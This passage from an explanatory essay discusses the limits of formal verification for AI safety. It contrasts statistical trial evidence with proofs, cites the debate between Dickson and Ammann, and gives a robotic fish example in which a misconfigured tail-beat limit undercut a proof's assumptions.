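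The first part needs measurements, while the second is mathematics. If 59 independent trials show no error above $\varepsilon$, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such trials would exceed it. This is useful but much weaker than a proof. It applies only to trials chosen in the same way, so a search that favours unusual motions would invalidate it.

Andrew Dickson made the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof guarantees something about a system of symbols, not about the physical world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies to critics. One answer is that a model doesn't have to be exact if it allows generously for what it leaves out. Engineers could probably find a suitable allowance for a slow robot in a calm tank, but for a robot that flaps hard in its own wake, an allowance large enough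 to be safe might be too large for the proof to be useful.

A proof about a controller applies to a robot only if the robot runs the controller as the proof describes it. Maloney and colleagues trained their robotic fish with a limit of 4 tail beats a second but mistakenly set it to 6 on the robot. In the pool, they could confirm only 62% of the tail's velocity power below 4 beats a second, compared with 97% in simulation. The fish still reached many of its targets, but a proof that assumed the lower limit would not have applied.
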